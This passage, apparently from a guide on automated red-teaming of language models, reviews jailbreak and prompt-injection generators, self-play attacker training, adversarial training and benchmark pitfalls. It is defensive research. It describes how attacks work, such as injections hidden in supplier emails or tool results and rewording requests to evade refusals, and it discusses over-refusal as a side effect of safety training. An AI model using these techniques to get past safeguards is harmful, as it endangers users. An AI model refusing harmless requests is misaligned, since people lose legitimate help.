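A generator's successful prompts can also be used to train the next generator. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of multi-turn jailbreaks this way. They began with 2,201 conversations from existing datasets and a pool of 3,010 harmful goals. In each round, generators trained on the current dataset wrote new conversations for the remaining goals, and four target models answered them. Two judges scored the answers.

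The team added a conversation to the dataset if it succeeded in at least 75% of the combinations of target model and judge, and if its embedding was close enough to that of the original goal. If it worked on some combinations and failed on others, another model rewrote it and the team tested it once more. The team discarded the rest and retrained the generators. They removed goals with an accepted attack from the pool, so that later rounds would concentrate on the remaining goals. The final dataset has 10,389 conversations covering 2,665 goals.

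A model given only instructions wrote adversarial prompts that succeeded against Mistral 7B 2% of the time, compared with 25% for a trained model. The success rate rose over the early rounds and then levelled off. For one generator and target, it passed 50% within five rounds.

The finished dataset makes the generators look stronger than they are, because it contains only the attacks that passed selection. Song and colleagues also tested the generators on 50 goals unlike those in training. The generators' conversations of two to six turns succeeded 15% to 21% of the time, depending on the target model, while the plain requests succeeded 8% to 14% of the time. On the finished dataset, the rates for the same three models ranged from 27% to 83%, depending on the judge. The results on new goals are the better guide to how the generators will perform in future use.

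Song and colleagues measure diversity by how evenly the conversations are spread over 26 categories of harm:

D = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ ÷ log 26,

where pᵢ is the share in category i. D is 1 for a perfectly even spread and 0 if everything falls in one category. Their dataset scores 0.94, and four earlier ones score between 0.68 and 0.84. But variety of subject doesn't guarantee variety of method. By their own count, two of seven kinds of technique account for 91% of the conversations. The loop also changed the mix of subjects, because it keeps whatever succeeds. Risky professional advice grew from 8% to 25% of the data, while fraud shrank from 20% to 9%.

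In a separate run, the team developed 880 conversations against an open-weight model and tried them on GPT-5. Llama Guard classified 32% as successful, compared with at most 9% for earlier datasets. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the success rate was 55%, compared with 42% to 52% for the earlier datasets, so most of the advantage disappeared. Neither judge matched human labels well on every target model. On one small model, Llama Guard flagged 60% of the harmless answers, and GPT-4o mini matched the human labels only 13% of the time.

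### How to judge a generator

A useful evaluation starts by measuring audited success, the share of attempts that people confirm as successful, or by estimating it from labelled samples. The team also has to check that each prompt is valid, meaning that a user could plausibly write it, it pursues its assigned goal, and it doesn't already contain the harmful answer. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a failure should recur when the team repeats the prompt, and that it should differ from known attacks.

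The team then needs to sort the confirmed successes into distinct failures. Similarity scores such as Self-BLEU are quick to compute, but they compare wording, and two differently worded prompts may exploit the same fault. Perez and colleagues clustered the successful questions and read the clusters, which is a reasonable first step. A stricter rule is to count two successes as one failure if the same correction would stop both. Applying this rule takes judgement, so the team should write it down before comparing generators.

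Coverage is the share of the harm policy, or of a list of techniques, for which the generator has at least one success. *AutoPI* (2026), which tests agents with prompt injections, notes that an attacker can have a high ASR but low coverage if it breaks many scenarios with a single technique. Coverage grows with the number of successes, so *AutoPI* compares attackers at equal sample sizes.

Unequal budgets can make a method look better than it is. In *Penumbra* (2026), which searches for violations of regulatory obligations, the guided search appeared to cover 1.69 or 2.25 times as much as simpler methods, but most of that advantage came from its larger budget. The real advantage per attack appeared by about 130 attacks and didn't grow over three times as many, so the extra budget was better used to test more obligations than to run more attacks against each one.

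Plotting distinct failures against tokens used shows a method's advantage and where it stops growing. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) does this for customer-service agents. Branching off from the middle of earlier conversations took 473,000 tokens to expose failures in 40 airline tasks, while starting every conversation afresh took 903,000.

The last test uses target models and goals that were not in the training data, because a generator may have learned to exploit the quirks of one model. A later section covers reusing a trained generator on new models.

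The pharmacy chain illustrates how these measures work together. Its team has two generators and lets each send up to 1,000 queries to the chatbot. Pharmacists read every answer the judge flags, and the team assumes for simplicity that the judge misses nothing.

| Measure | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR per attempt, according to the judge | 60% | 24% |
| ASR per attempt, confirmed by pharmacists | 42% | 20% |
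| Distinct failures per 1,000 queries | 5 | 40 |
| Prompts a customer might plausibly write | 71% | 94% |
| Groups of medicines with a failure, out of 20 | 3 | 16 |
| Confirmed ASR on a chatbot absent from training | 4% | 11% |

Generator A has more than twice the confirmed ASR of B and finds an eighth as many failures. The reason is that 40% of its prompts trigger the same fault, and four other faults account for 0.5% each. Generator B triggers 40 faults, each with 0.5% of its prompts. If pᵢ is the chance that a prompt triggers fault i, the expected number of distinct faults after n queries is

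Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ].

After ten queries, this gives 1.2 faults for A and 2.0 for B, which is too small a gap to notice in a short trial. After 100 queries, it gives 2.6 and 15.8, and after 1,000 it gives 5.0 and 39.7. Another run of 10,000 queries to A, ten times as long as the first, would almost certainly find nothing new.

Generator A is still useful to a team that already knows about the fault it elicits most often and wants many examples for testing a correction. In 1,000 queries, it produces about 400 examples of that fault, while B produces about five of each fault. B is the better choice for finding out what else is wrong with the chatbot.

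## Using generated attacks to make a model more robust

A developer can use a good generator's attacks to correct the target model as well as test it. In adversarial training, the developer mixes these attacks into the model's training tasks and rewards the model for resisting them.

The reward also has to cover the model's ordinary work. Suppose the pharmacy lets its chatbot summarise emails from suppliers, and one email hides an instruction to send customers' names to an outside address. A chatbot that refuses to open any email would resist this attack but couldn't summarise the emails. The team can avoid training the chatbot to do this by rewarding it only when it both ignores the hidden instruction and writes the summary.

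With a jailbreak, the request itself is harmful, so there is no legitimate task to finish. The developer therefore adds harmless requests that resemble the attacks. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, describe a reward of this kind:

reward = S for a harmful request, and S × C for a harmless one,

where S is 1 if the response is safe and 0 otherwise, and C is 1 if the response fully does what the user asked and 0 otherwise. A model that refuses everything earns full reward on the harmful requests and nothing on the harmless ones.

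Making a model safer still often leads it to refuse more harmless requests, a problem called over-refusal. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. A fall in attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also measures how the model handles harmless requests before and after training.

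### Why a fixed set of attacks runs out

A model can learn the patterns in a stored set of attacks and remain vulnerable to others. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI had trained GPT-5.1 extensively to resist direct prompt injections, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. When an automated attacker later discovered a new class of these attacks, GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of them.

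A fixed set also stops teaching the model anything once the model resists most of it. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If all the responses earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt. With eight independent responses and a probability *q* of resisting the attack each time, the chance of this is

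q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸.

It is under 1% when the model resists half the time and 92% when the model resists 99% of the time. Zheng and colleagues discard such prompts before training. To continue training, a developer needs new attacks that still work.

### Training an attacker and its defenders together

In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, an attacker model that it keeps for internal use. OpenAI trained it by self-play, in which an attacker and the models defending against it learn at the same time. When the defenders learn to resist one attack, the attacker has to find another, which the defenders must then learn to resist. OpenAI took most of the tasks from its ordinary training, such as searching the web, handling email or writing code, and added a place for an attack. Each round of training has seven steps.

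1. The training program picks a task and one of the defenders.
2. It picks a place for the attack, usually in the result of a tool call, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the agent send a secret key to an outside server.
3. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises it. It then submits one final attack, and the program discards the trial runs.
4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns no reward.
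5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The program checks whether the attack achieved its goal, which earns GPT-Red its reward, and whether the defender resisted and finished the task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The trial runs in the third step make the search more efficient. In a test with an attacker without such training, repeatedly revising one attack achieved more goals than using the same number of queries on independent attempts.

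The validity checks keep the attacks realistic. An outsider might control a web page but not the search tool that fetches it, so GPT-Red is allowed to change only one tool result or a few unprotected files. Without this limit, it could earn rewards by editing things no real attacker could reach. For jailbreaks, OpenAI also rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation. Nguyen and colleagues found empty successes of this kind when they read the outputs of a translation attack.

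An attacker could still exploit the scoring. In one task, the rules banned Unicode symbols and the attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, which the scoring program counted as a violation. Training on such false successes would teach a defender to refuse harmless requests. OpenAI later improved the scoring to remove ambiguities.

In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often underwent mode collapse. Using many defenders with different weaknesses reduced the problem, because no one attack worked on all of them. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine fixed models and tried each successful attack on the other eight, the attacks often failed.

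GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5. Its training took roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run. OpenAI then used the finished attacker to write prompt injections to train GPT-5.6.

A smaller controlled experiment gives the best evidence that training the attacker helps. Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model that wrote attacks from instructions, the same kind of model that could also test and revise its attacks, and an attacker trained by self-play. The self-play attacker produced the fastest improvement and the most robust defender on held-out attacks. No such comparison exists for GPT-5.6, which differs from earlier models in many other ways.

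### OpenAI's results

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) compares the GPT-Red attacker with human attackers on an internal copy of the 2025 prompt-injection contest described by Dziemian and colleagues. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, and people succeeded in 13%. GPT-Red had not been trained on these scenarios or goals. Part of its advantage came from testing attacks on the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could query the target, so the comparison applies to GPT-Red with its tools and query budget. Wallace and colleagues note that people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider.

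GPT-Red also worked outside the test environments. It practised on a simulation of an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a costly new item to sell at the same price and cancel another customer's order.

The results for GPT-5.6 come from several tests. Sol is the most capable model in the family, Terra is cheaper, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest.

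| Test | Attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contest scenarios, new attacks | GPT-Red, revising against each model | ASR per attempt of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna |
| Held-out attacks and domains | The stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, plus datasets and a domain withheld from training | Over 50% to 89% resisted |
| Contest scenarios, recorded attacks | Written by people in 2025 | 100% resisted |
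| Direct prompt injections | GPT-Red | ASR per attempt of 0.05% for Sol |

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the first row's figures, which OpenAI added to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) in August. These figures are measured per query to the target, so they can't be compared directly with the 84% for GPT-5.1, which is measured per scenario. OpenAI did find a steady decline across its models on the per-attempt measure. It ran the test without the additional safeguards in its products, so a real attacker would probably succeed less often.

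The held-out tests are more demanding. Wallace and colleagues measured how often each attack worked on a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also withheld one dataset in each domain, such as web search, and the entire agentic coding domain. Depending on the test, between 11% and almost half of the attacks still counted as successful, though some of these may be scoring errors.

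Splitting the attacks by strength makes the test harder, but the test isn't independent of the training data because GPT-Red generated both. A strong attack in the test may be a better version of a weak one in the training data, so a good result shows that the model can resist stronger attacks of a familiar kind. Results on the withheld datasets and coding tasks are better evidence of wider robustness.

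The recorded contest attacks are the most independent test in the table because they came from people. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. One was initially scored as a success, but a human check found that the score was wrong. A determined attacker would revise the attacks against GPT-5.6, which nobody had done here.

The training's side effects are harder to judge. OpenAI reports that it didn't affect GPT-5.6's general capabilities or its results on tests for over-refusal, but gives no figures. Without them, outsiders can't rule out a small drop in performance on harmless tasks, which could affect far more users than attacks do.

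### Tests by other organisations

Anthropic, a competitor, ran the most useful outside test and reports the results in its system card for Claude Opus 5. The test used 1,130 attacks from a later contest run by Gray Swan, a security company. The contest had 28 new scenarios, and the organisers had selected attacks that worked on several models.

| Model | OpenAI's test, ASR per attempt | Gray Swan attacks, one attempt | Gray Swan attacks, within 15 attempts |
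|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | | | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | | 0.2% | 2.0% |

Sol did barely better than GPT-5.5 on these attacks. The three GPT-5.6 models also ranked in opposite orders in the two tests, with Luna the most robust in OpenAI's and by far the least robust in Anthropic's. This suggests that OpenAI's figures depend heavily on how GPT-Red attacks. GPT-5.5 had also been trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red, so comparing Sol with it understates what the whole programme achieved.

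Anthropic ran the test and has an interest in the result, and its own model ranked first. It tested Claude without additional safeguards and the other models through their public services, which may have had some. That difference would favour the competitors, if anything. The attacks were fixed, so the test doesn't measure how well each model would resist attacks that people had revised against it.

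If each attempt on Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 38% of the time. The actual figure was 20%, probably because successes cluster in the scenarios where the model is weakest.

GPT-5.6 gained less against jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red was trained less on jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks, and OpenAI found Sol about as robust to multi-turn jailbreaks as GPT-5.5. Zheng and colleagues tested Luna with X-Teaming, an automated attack that adapts over up to seven turns, and found that it succeeded on 57% of goals. Three other leading models did worse, with attack success rates of up to 85%.

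OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the next model resisted 99.79% of indirect injection attempts, up from 96.23%. The failure rate fell by a factor of about 18, but the test again uses GPT-Red. The jailbreak tests are better designed, because half of the fixed prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data and the multi-turn attackers were also new to the model. Astra did better than its predecessors on both kinds of test, and OpenAI's tests suggest that it refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6. Prompt injection remains a problem across the industry. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of business tasks from the security vendor PromptArmor, includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider.

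### Letting each round of attacks guide the next repair

GPT-Red needed resources that few organisations have. ReSI, a method from October 2026, works at a smaller scale and chooses the repair based on which attacks currently succeed. Each round has three stages.

In the first stage, three automated attack methods run against the target model, and the system keeps the attacks that a judge gives the highest score for harm. In the second, it runs short training trials that pair each source of attacks with each of several training methods. It ranks them by how far they reduce the ASR on 128 held-out requests and keeps the best two. In the third, it trains on the full data and accepts a new version only if it meets three conditions:

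- the ASR is lower than in the previous round
- the share of harmless requests that the model fully answers is at most three percentage points below the original model's
- its score for following instructions is also at most three points below the original's.

Comparing each version with the original model shows how losses add up across rounds. For example, a model that lost three points in each of three rounds would be nine points worse than the original. If a version refuses too many harmless requests, the system adds harmless counterparts of the attacks to its training data. The best accepted version becomes the target for the next round of attacks, and the process stops when no new version passes.

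In the second round for a Qwen model, for example, one source of attacks did best in the short trials, so the system trained the model on more attacks from that source. Its instruction-following score then fell from the original 98% to 92%. The system rejected that version and trained it further with reinforcement learning, which raised the score to 96%, and the new version passed.

Ministral, initially the most vulnerable of the four models, shows both the gains and the drawbacks. A3 and MAGIC are earlier safety training methods.

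| Training | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, X-Teaming | Harmless requests fully answered | Science questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 100% | 96.0% | 71% |
| A3 | 20% | 96% | 90.4% | 67% |
| MAGIC | 9% | 79% | 83.6% | 68% |
| ReSI | 3% | 28% | 93.2% | 66% |

MAGIC reduced the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, the set related to ReSI's training data, from 85% to 9%, but the model then fully answered 31 fewer of the 250 harmless requests. ReSI reduced the attack success rate further, and its model fully answered only seven fewer. ReSI also lowered the model's score on the science questions by five points; the conditions for accepting a version did not cover those questions.

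The best evidence for ReSI is its result against X-Teaming, because ReSI did not use X-Teaming for training or for choosing between versions. Under this attack, the average ASR per goal across the four models fell from 86% to 31%. However, the same GPT-4o judge selected the attacks, supplied the reinforcement learning rewards and scored the final tests, so some of the improvement may come from learning the judge's errors.

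The results on harmless requests are weaker evidence. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of the requests they used to choose versions were also in the final test. The standard check uses only 50 harmless requests, so chance alone could easily decide the outcome. A version passes with one extra refusal, which lowers its score by two points, but fails with two, which lower it by four.

### Splitting attacks between training and testing

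Randomly splitting attacks between training and test sets can hide a repaired model's weaknesses, as it can a classifier's, so the developer should keep entire attack families, domains and sources out of training and use them for testing.

1. Record the family of each attack (the fault it exploits), its domain (such as email, web pages or code) and its source (the generator, contest or team that produced it).
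2. Group revisions and near-copies of the same attack, and keep each group together.
3. Set aside at least one entire family, one domain and one source. Exclude any attack that belongs to one of them from the training data, and from the training of any generator that will supply more attacks.
4. Divide the remaining groups at random into a training set, a development set for choosing between versions of the model, and a test of familiar attacks.
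5. Add harmless counterparts to every set, each kept with the attack it resembles.
6. Train the model, choose a version using the development set, and only then run the final tests. Use a judge that played no part in the training, and test the original model in the same way.
7. Have people or a new generator revise attacks against the repaired model, with a fixed number of attempts per goal.

Withholding a domain is worthwhile because robustness can vary greatly between domains. Without additional safeguards, Claude Mythos 5 failed on 0.45% of attempts in Anthropic's coding test and on 29.7% in its browser test, although the two tests also used different attacks.

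The developer should report each result separately. The pharmacy's team might get these figures for the chatbot that reads supplier emails, with attack success rate (ASR) counted per attempt.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, new attacks of familiar kinds | 40% | 2% |
| ASR, withheld domain | 42% | 8% |
| ASR, withheld family | 36% | 25% |
| ASR, withheld source | 30% | 18% |
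| Harmless emails handled correctly | 97% | 91% |

Judging by the first row alone, the team would think it had almost solved the problem. The training carried over well to a new domain but poorly to a new family and a new source, so the team needs more varied attacks, preferably from another generator or from people. It also needs more harmless emails in the training data, because if the chatbot reads 10,000 harmless emails a month, it now mishandles 600 more of them than it did before the training.

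Once the team uses these results to plan another repair, the withheld attacks have influenced the training. The team can then add them to the training set, but it needs to withhold a different attack family, domain and source for the next test.

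## Re-running old attacks on new models

A team can re-run its stored attacks on each new version of a model with almost no effort. The results work well as a regression test, a term from software engineering for a check that an old fault is still fixed. They are a poor measure of present safety, meaning how often the model would fail against the attacks people would use on it now, although many people read them that way.

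### Checking that old faults stay fixed

A regression test checks for particular faults, so it can use old attacks that the developer already knows. If the pharmacy's team replays 200 stored attacks and three work on the new chatbot, the team knows which faults have come back and can look for what changed. A replay can also expose faults that were there all along, as when LLMail-Inject attacks worked on models that weren't used in the contest.

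One replay per attack is too few, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. An attack that works 5% of the time needs about 60 replays for a 95% chance of working at least once. The test should also include a few rewordings of each attack, since the developer may have blocked the stored wording without fixing the underlying fault.

A stored attack that still works is good evidence that the new model is vulnerable, but a failed attack is weak evidence of safety because the red team kept the attack for its success against an earlier model, the new model may have seen it in training, and defenders have had time to study it.

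### How selection distorts a comparison

Red teams often store the attacks that worked and discard the rest. This alone can make an unchanged model appear to improve. Suppose a team tries 1,100 attacks once each on a model, and 100 of them always work while the other 1,000 work one time in ten. The team will store about 200 successful attacks. When it replays them on the same model, the 100 reliable attacks work again, but only about ten of the 100 others do, so the attack success rate (ASR) per attempt falls from 100% to 55%. A team that replayed the stored attacks only on a new version would mistake this drop for the developer's improvement. Replaying them on the old version too removes the error.

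Selection also favours a model's own successor over other companies' models. Suppose a red team tries 1,000 attacks on model A, chosen to represent what attackers currently do. Two hundred work, and the team stores them as its test suite. The developer trains the successor, A2, to resist those 200. Another company releases model B without ever having seen them. If somebody ran all 1,000 attacks on each model, these would succeed:

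| Attacks | Model A | Successor A2 | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 200 in the suite | 200 (100%) | 4 (2%) | 30 (15%) |
| The 800 that failed on A | 0 (0%) | 96 (12%) | 40 (5%) |
| All 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 100 (10%) | 70 (7%) |

A2 looks more than seven times as robust as B on the suite, but B is more robust across all 1,000 attacks. Although A2 is better than A, nearly all the attacks that succeed on A2 are ones the team discarded because they failed on A. If the team had stored a random 200 of the 1,000 attacks, including failures, it could expect about 20 to succeed on A2 and 14 on B. That gap is too small to show which model is more robust, but the sample wouldn't be biased towards A2.

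New models sometimes fail against attacks when their predecessors resisted them. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports on the study that used five judges from five companies, which now covers three Anthropic models. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 26.7% of attempts concerning phishing and ransomware and 21.9% of those concerning software exploits. On the newer Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, both rates were at or near zero. Fable 5.1's weakest subject was psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attempts succeeded. Re-running only attacks saved from Opus 4.8's worst subjects would therefore have found almost no weaknesses in Fable 5.1.

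Franco used two attack methods on all three models. Across both methods, the attack success rate (ASR) per attempt was 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1. A newer attacker model, which Franco used only on Fable 5.1, may explain part of the rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. But a stronger attacker wouldn't explain why the ASR on child safety roughly halved under one of the methods, so Fable 5.1 probably has different weaknesses from Fable 5.

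How well old attacks work on a new model also depends on the robustness of the model they were developed against. NIST, which helped to analyse a Gray Swan contest, reports that attacks developed against more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way round. Rainbow Teaming's prompts followed a similar pattern. A test suite built from attacks on a weak model may therefore make every strong model look safe.

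Writing prompts without a target model avoids much of this bias. Scale Labs, part of the data-labelling company Scale, describes a dataset in which red teamers wrote 91.5% of the prompts without aiming at any specific model. The person who selected the final prompts had written none of them and had seen no model's responses. But nobody knows beforehand whether such prompts work, so the set may include many that fail on every model.

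### Prompts that the model has already seen

Once attacks are public, they can end up in a new model's training data, a problem known as contamination. A developer may add them on purpose, as examples of what to refuse, or collect them by accident with other text from the web. The model may then score well only because it was trained on the same attacks.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten publicly available guard models, including versions of Llama Guard, on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, correctly classified 91.0% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones. The gap was only 6.5 percentage points for one of IBM's Granite Guardian models. Young suggests that training data contamination may explain the large drops.

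It may, but the new prompts also differed in kind. More than half of them presented a harmful request as business or research, which is harder to recognise than an open one. The published totals also imply that 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the 145 new ones, so a guard that let everything through would have scored 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones. A cleaner test would have the same people write all the prompts in the same way, then publish half and hold back the rest.

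Old tests also lose their value when nearly every model passes them. A Stanford catalogue marks Mazeika and colleagues' HarmBench benchmark as saturated in the version that HELM Safety runs on 81 models. That version sends the 400 harmful requests directly, without the original benchmark's automated attacks. Plain requests therefore no longer separate the models, but the result doesn't show how the same models would do on disguised requests.

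### An audit of AdvBench and HarmBench

A stored set may also have been a poor sample of attacks from the start. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) examined two of the most widely used sets: AdvBench, which has 520 harmful requests, and the standard part of HarmBench, which has 200. They turned each request into an embedding and counted it as a duplicate if its cosine similarity to another request reached a threshold.

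At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of the requests in AdvBench were near-identical to another request in the set, and over 11% still were at 0.99. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates, with 16% at 0.85, although a matching sample of mathematics problems had only 3.5%.

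Duplicates make a test look more precise than it is. When Golchin and Wetter kept one request from each group of duplicates at a threshold of 0.9, AdvBench shrank from 520 requests to 207. For a measured attack success rate of 10%, 520 independent requests would give a 95% margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points, while 207 would give about 4.1. A subject with many near-copies also has more weight in the score, so a model that handles it well scores better than it would on a varied set.

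AdvBench and HarmBench both rely heavily on alarming words. Many requests name a crime or say the user wants to escape detection, which Golchin and Wetter argue real attackers rarely do. A model can refuse such requests by reacting to the vocabulary, and seven of the ten models they tested had an attack success rate (ASR) under 3% on AdvBench. When they reworded the requests to remove the alarming language, the average ASR per request on AdvBench rose from 3.9% to 87.5%. On HarmBench, it was 10.6% before the rewording and 79.1% afterwards.

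The rise probably overstates the effect of wording alone, because rewording may make a request vaguer or milder, and a model could reasonably answer that version. GPT-5.1 also both reworded the requests and judged the answers. Golchin and Wetter work for Labelbox, a data-labelling company that may benefit from doubts about free datasets. The number of duplicates is firmer evidence, since counting them requires no judge and anyone can repeat the count on the public files.

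### Static and adaptive attacks

A replay also leaves out the other attacks a real attacker would try after a refusal. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk that presents Gray Swan's contest platform, argues that existing benchmarks for agents give a false sense of security because their attacks are fixed and don't adapt. The talk promotes an alternative to these benchmarks, but Franco's results support its argument.

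Franco attacked each model with 7,826 harmful goals. For the static attacks, software applied six fixed transformations to each goal, making 46,956 attempts per model. The strongest adaptive attack was a tree search, in which an attacker model generated several prompts for each goal and developed the most promising ones over up to three rounds, using the target's replies.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
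|---|---|---|
| Static attacks, ASR per attempt | 0.17% | 0.04% |
| Static attacks, highest possible ASR per goal | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Tree search, ASR per goal | 8.52% | 5.02% |
| Tree search, ASR among attempts that drew a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% |

The per-attempt figures exaggerate the gap, because a tree search can send many prompts while a static attempt sends only one. The second row allows for this by assuming that every static success achieved a different goal. By that measure, the tree search did about eight times as well as the static attacks on Opus 4.8, rather than 50. The gap is still large, and a team that replayed only the static attacks would have concluded that both models were nearly immune.

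An adaptive test can be short. Just over half of the tree search's successes against Fable 5 came at the first step, and later rounds added fewer and fewer.

Fable 5 seems clearly harder to break by tree search than Opus 4.8, but much of the difference comes from how often each model replied. Across tree search and a simpler persuasion attack, Fable 5 returned some text in 56.1% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 91.0%. An empty reply can't contain anything harmful, so it counts as a resisted attack. Among the tree-search attempts that got a reply, the two models failed at almost the same rate.

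Counting empty replies as successes for the defence is partly fair, since they give the attacker nothing. But a model that leaves so many prompts unanswered may also fail to answer legitimate ones, and Franco tested no harmless requests. The two models replied to different attempts, so similar ASRs among the replies don't show that they are equally robust. Under the persuasion attack, Fable 5 had a lower ASR even when only replies are counted, at 0.7% compared with 3.1% for Opus 4.8.

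Another way to estimate a model's current safety is to measure how much it would cost to attack. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports the cost of reliably jailbreaking four models under identical conditions. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. This method takes far more work than re-running old attacks because testers have to attack each new model afresh, and the result depends on their skill.

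### Reusing a generator instead of its attacks

A team can also store the generator and have it write new attacks for each model. The model can't have been trained on these new prompts, although they may resemble old ones. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a generator still works on models that played no part in its training. They trained the generator last against GPT-5.6 Terra, then used it unchanged for prompt injections against six other models.

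The test has 560 simulated cases in which an agent reads material containing hidden instructions. The generator had trained on one of the three kinds of task, so the last column is calculated from the results for the other two. The stored attack is a single template that comes with the benchmark.

| Target model | Stored attack, one attempt | Generator, one attempt | Generator, within ten attempts | Within ten, other kinds of task |
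|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 21.4% | 47.3% | 32% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0% | 14.2% | 35.5% | 31% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 7.7% | 22.3% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0% | 6.6% | 21.8% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0% | 71.4% | 95.4% | 96% |
| Qwen3.6 27B with a trained defence | 3.6% | 49.0% | 87.1% | 91% |

The generator worked on all six models, while the stored attack failed completely on five. Before training, the generator's starting model had no success on five of the six and reached only 0.2% within ten attempts on Muse Spark, so training taught it something that works beyond the targets it was trained on. Its success varied widely across the models, and on GPT-6 Luna and GLM 5.3 Flash it did much worse on kinds of task that were not in its training.

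An adversarial prompt generator can also stay useful when a developer updates a model. Yin and colleagues trained the generator further on Muse Spark 1.2, which raised its attack success rate within ten attempts from 35.5% to 82.3%. With no more training, it still reached 73.9% on the newer Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta had reported to be more resistant to prompt injection. On that newer model, the generator without the extra Muse Spark 1.2 training reached 22.0%, and the stored attack reached 0%.

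However, a single well-known template is a weak baseline. Anthropic's test also used fixed attacks, but a varied set from a contest, and 3.1% of them worked on GPT-5.6 Sol at the first attempt. Four of the six models here are the fast, low-cost versions in their families, so the results may not extend to the most capable ones. A generator can also become outdated, because a developer can train on its output, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. A low ASR from an old generator then has the same weakness as one from old attacks.

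### How public trackers respond

Organisations that publish model rankings have to test new releases quickly and keep their tests from leaking. In early December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed both 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data, and gets new adaptive attacks from public contests in which the models are anonymous. In the November contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

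Keeping the items private reduces contamination but doesn't remove selection bias, since attacks from a contest still depend on which models took part. Readers also have to trust Gray Swan to find the duplicates and bad labels in its own data.

Models that tend to refuse requests need a different remedy. The Safety Index, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026, tests each model on harmful and harmless requests about the same types of harm. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) points out that if the index used only harmful requests, a model that refused everything would get the highest score. The index averages the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones answered, with more weight on the refusals. With a hypothetical weighting of two to one, a model that refused everything would score 67 out of 100, while one that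 refused 95% of the harmful requests and answered 90% of the harmless ones would score 93.

The index combines four public test sets with a fifth of the firm's own, which checks whether refusals hold under common attack techniques. The public sets may lose value as developers train on them. The first version covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, so it leaves out many of the borderline requests that models are most likely to refuse unnecessarily. It tests closed models through their developers' own services, but open-weight models without separate safety classifiers. A gap between the two groups may therefore come partly from the filters around the models.

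Scale Labs maintains FORTRESS, one of the four public sets, and adds private prompts on its own leaderboard to guard against contamination. It reports separate scores for risk and over-refusal, which makes models harder to rank but lets a hospital and a children's education company weigh the two kinds of error differently.

### Keeping a suite useful

A team that wants both a regression test and a measure of current safety should keep two lists of attacks. An attack can stay on the regression list for as long as the product exists, because an old fault can return in any release. The team needs to update the list that measures current safety regularly.

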